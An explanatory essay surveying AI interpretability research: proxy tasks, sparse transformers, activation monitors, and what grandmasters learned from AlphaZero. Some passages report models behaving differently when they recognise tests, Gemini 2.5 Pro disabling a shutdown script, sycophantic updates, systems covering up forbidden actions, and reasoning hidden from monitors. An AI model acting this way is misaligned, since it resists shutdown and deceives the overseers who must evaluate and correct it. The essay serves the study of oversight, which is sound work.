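The properties he lists don't help much, because Rule 30 has them too and nobody has found a shortcut for computing its middle column. People also didn't design the weights. The comparison with biology is more useful, because biologists have explained a great deal, and doctors have used those explanations to cure diseases, although nobody has completely explained a single cell. This is a good reason to continue with interpretability, but not to expect complete explanations.

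Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* takes the comparison further. Biologists have to work with imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can read every value in a network and run as many experiments as they can afford. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their microprocessor, and the standard methods still missed how it works, so access is not enough. Goodfire's evidence of structure inside models is more relevant. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The essay also estimates that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time in 2025, so a short list of successes may partly reflect a small field. (Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in optimism.)

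Potts and Goodfire draw different lessons from an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage rash decisions. Goodfire argues that good interpretability tools might have helped OpenAI trace the problem before release, because expert testers had already noticed that something felt off. Potts observes that, as far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without looking at circuits or activations. He admits that he still has no success story for interpretability in AI safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

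Amodei also argues for continuing interpretability research because the law requires explanations for some decisions, and because models that predict DNA and protein sequences may contain biological knowledge that interpretability could extract. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They reply that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. If the goal is a scan of this kind, Amodei and his critics disagree more about how to achieve it than about the goal itself.

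Reverse engineering still attracts interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

### Starting from a question

Smith and colleagues now start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and find a version of it, which they call a proxy task, that they can study in a current model. They judge a method by whether it helps solve the proxy task. In one example, researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and a second group that doesn't know the goal tries to discover it. This tests understanding of the model, but success is much easier to check than it would be if the aim were to understand everything in the model.

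Their main case study comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's interpretability team calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. When the team subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

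In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses how simple this was. Despite years of research, sparse autoencoders did no better here than a single subtraction. The work required only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

The figure of 8 per cent is a rough estimate. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate may be higher. But altering activations can have side effects, which may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Several other alterations stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. The result is still a good reason to distrust the original 0 per cent, and whether to trust that figure was what Anthropic most urgently needed to know.

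Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. Smith and colleagues studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

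One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected that choosing research for its payoff within about ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Smith and colleagues call reverse engineering one bet among several, not something everyone should abandon, and ask researchers to judge it by what it helps them do.

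### Training networks that are easier to explain

Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying the training instead of the trained network. Another option is to change the training so that the network is easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left, so each neuron has only a few connections.

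The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks in computer code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks needs only 12 small parts and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough that a researcher could check them all by hand.

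In another task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head gives each opening bracket a value and averages the values over all the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. This account predicts that the model will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

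| List | Opening brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model did often get them wrong, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a failure nobody had noticed is much more convincing than one that only fits known behaviour. But the researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

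If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to explain but worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training these models is also very inefficient, because the training program calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those set to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

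A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But most people who need an explanation need one for an existing model. OpenAI has therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. The results are preliminary, and an explanation of the sparse model describes the ordinary one only as accurately as the bridges translate between them.

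### Leaving the explanation to AI systems

AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and researchers are giving them larger parts of the work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first describes the model's activations in text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

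Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it had recognised a test, even though it hadn't said so in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. This was sensible because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information that only the second copy can use. A person reading a fluent description then couldn't tell from the text alone that it was misleading.

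AI agents can also reduce a model's faults, at least on the available tests, without anyone finding out what causes them. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents search for training methods that would reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than those that 28 experienced researchers developed for the same tests in up to eight hours. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

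Suppose an AI system produced a complete account of a language model, but no person could follow it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, the AI system might understand the model. But the account would not be an explanation for us, on the view that people who use an explanation must be able to recognise what makes it explanatory.

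An explanation too long for people to read could still be useful, just as a mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof that is too long to read. But people trust such a proof because they understand the fairly short program that checks it. No comparable checker exists for explanations of large networks, although Gross and colleagues' proofs do a similar job for networks with a few thousand weights. Without one, anyone who relies on the explanation is trusting a second network that may be as hard to explain as the first.

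Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". But he hopes new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

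Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero, which plays chess better than they do. They searched its activations for directions corresponding to particular chess plans. They kept a direction only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn the concept it represented from examples. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept.

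Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best chess players, each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, including the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives the results as percentages but doesn't say which player was which.

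| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

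One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The natural move was to put a bishop on a good square immediately. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king's defences, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two at the end.

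The lesson didn't always work. Another concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more weight to rules such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero learned without those rules.

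The grandmasters saw examples of the concepts, with no explanation in words. A few examples could be enough because the players already knew so much chess. A beginner who only knew how the pieces move would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles. K(y | x) reflects this difference because it can be small when a reader's existing knowledge x already contains most of what is needed to produce y. Whether something is too complex to explain therefore depends partly on what the recipient already knows, which education can change.

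The players learned what AlphaZero would do in certain positions, but not how its network computes those moves. It is also hard to tell how completely they understood the ideas, as Newsroom America's summary notes. The method may not carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists also have to explain their methods to one another, whereas a grandmaster can win with a move that is hard to justify in words.

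### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Finding one harmful mechanism is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but showing that it has none requires knowing something about the whole model. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

Partial explanations can still provide evidence that a model lacks a particular kind of fault. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. In trials on models with deliberately planted goals, the auditor's method finds 90 per cent of the goals and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing in the suspect model, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 1 per cent. But a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one. If the method finds only half of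 those, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. The auditor can't do this calculation for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, because there are no trials for it.

It also matters whether the gaps in an explanation are random. The summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through", if other techniques fill in the gaps. Suppose a harmful plan uses the same concept at ten steps. If a monitor detects that concept 90 per cent of the time, and its misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten steps is one in ten billion. But if the concept is among the 10 per cent that the monitor can never detect, the monitor will miss the plan every time.

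According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, but now at several levels of abstraction.

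One reason for the change is that some AI systems have already behaved dangerously. Lindsey mentions systems that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to such an act, and a partial explanation is useful here because they already know what they have to explain. They can also use what they find to choose a response. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The right response may be quite different depending on whether the model was confused or sabotaged the code deliberately.

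The other reason is that people may be losing an easier way to monitor models, which is to read their written reasoning. This works only if models write down the important reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

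Such monitoring is harder than investigation, because the monitor has to detect a fault before anyone knows it exists. A good score on today's tests may be only weak evidence that it can. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made up of such cases but miss subtler deception.
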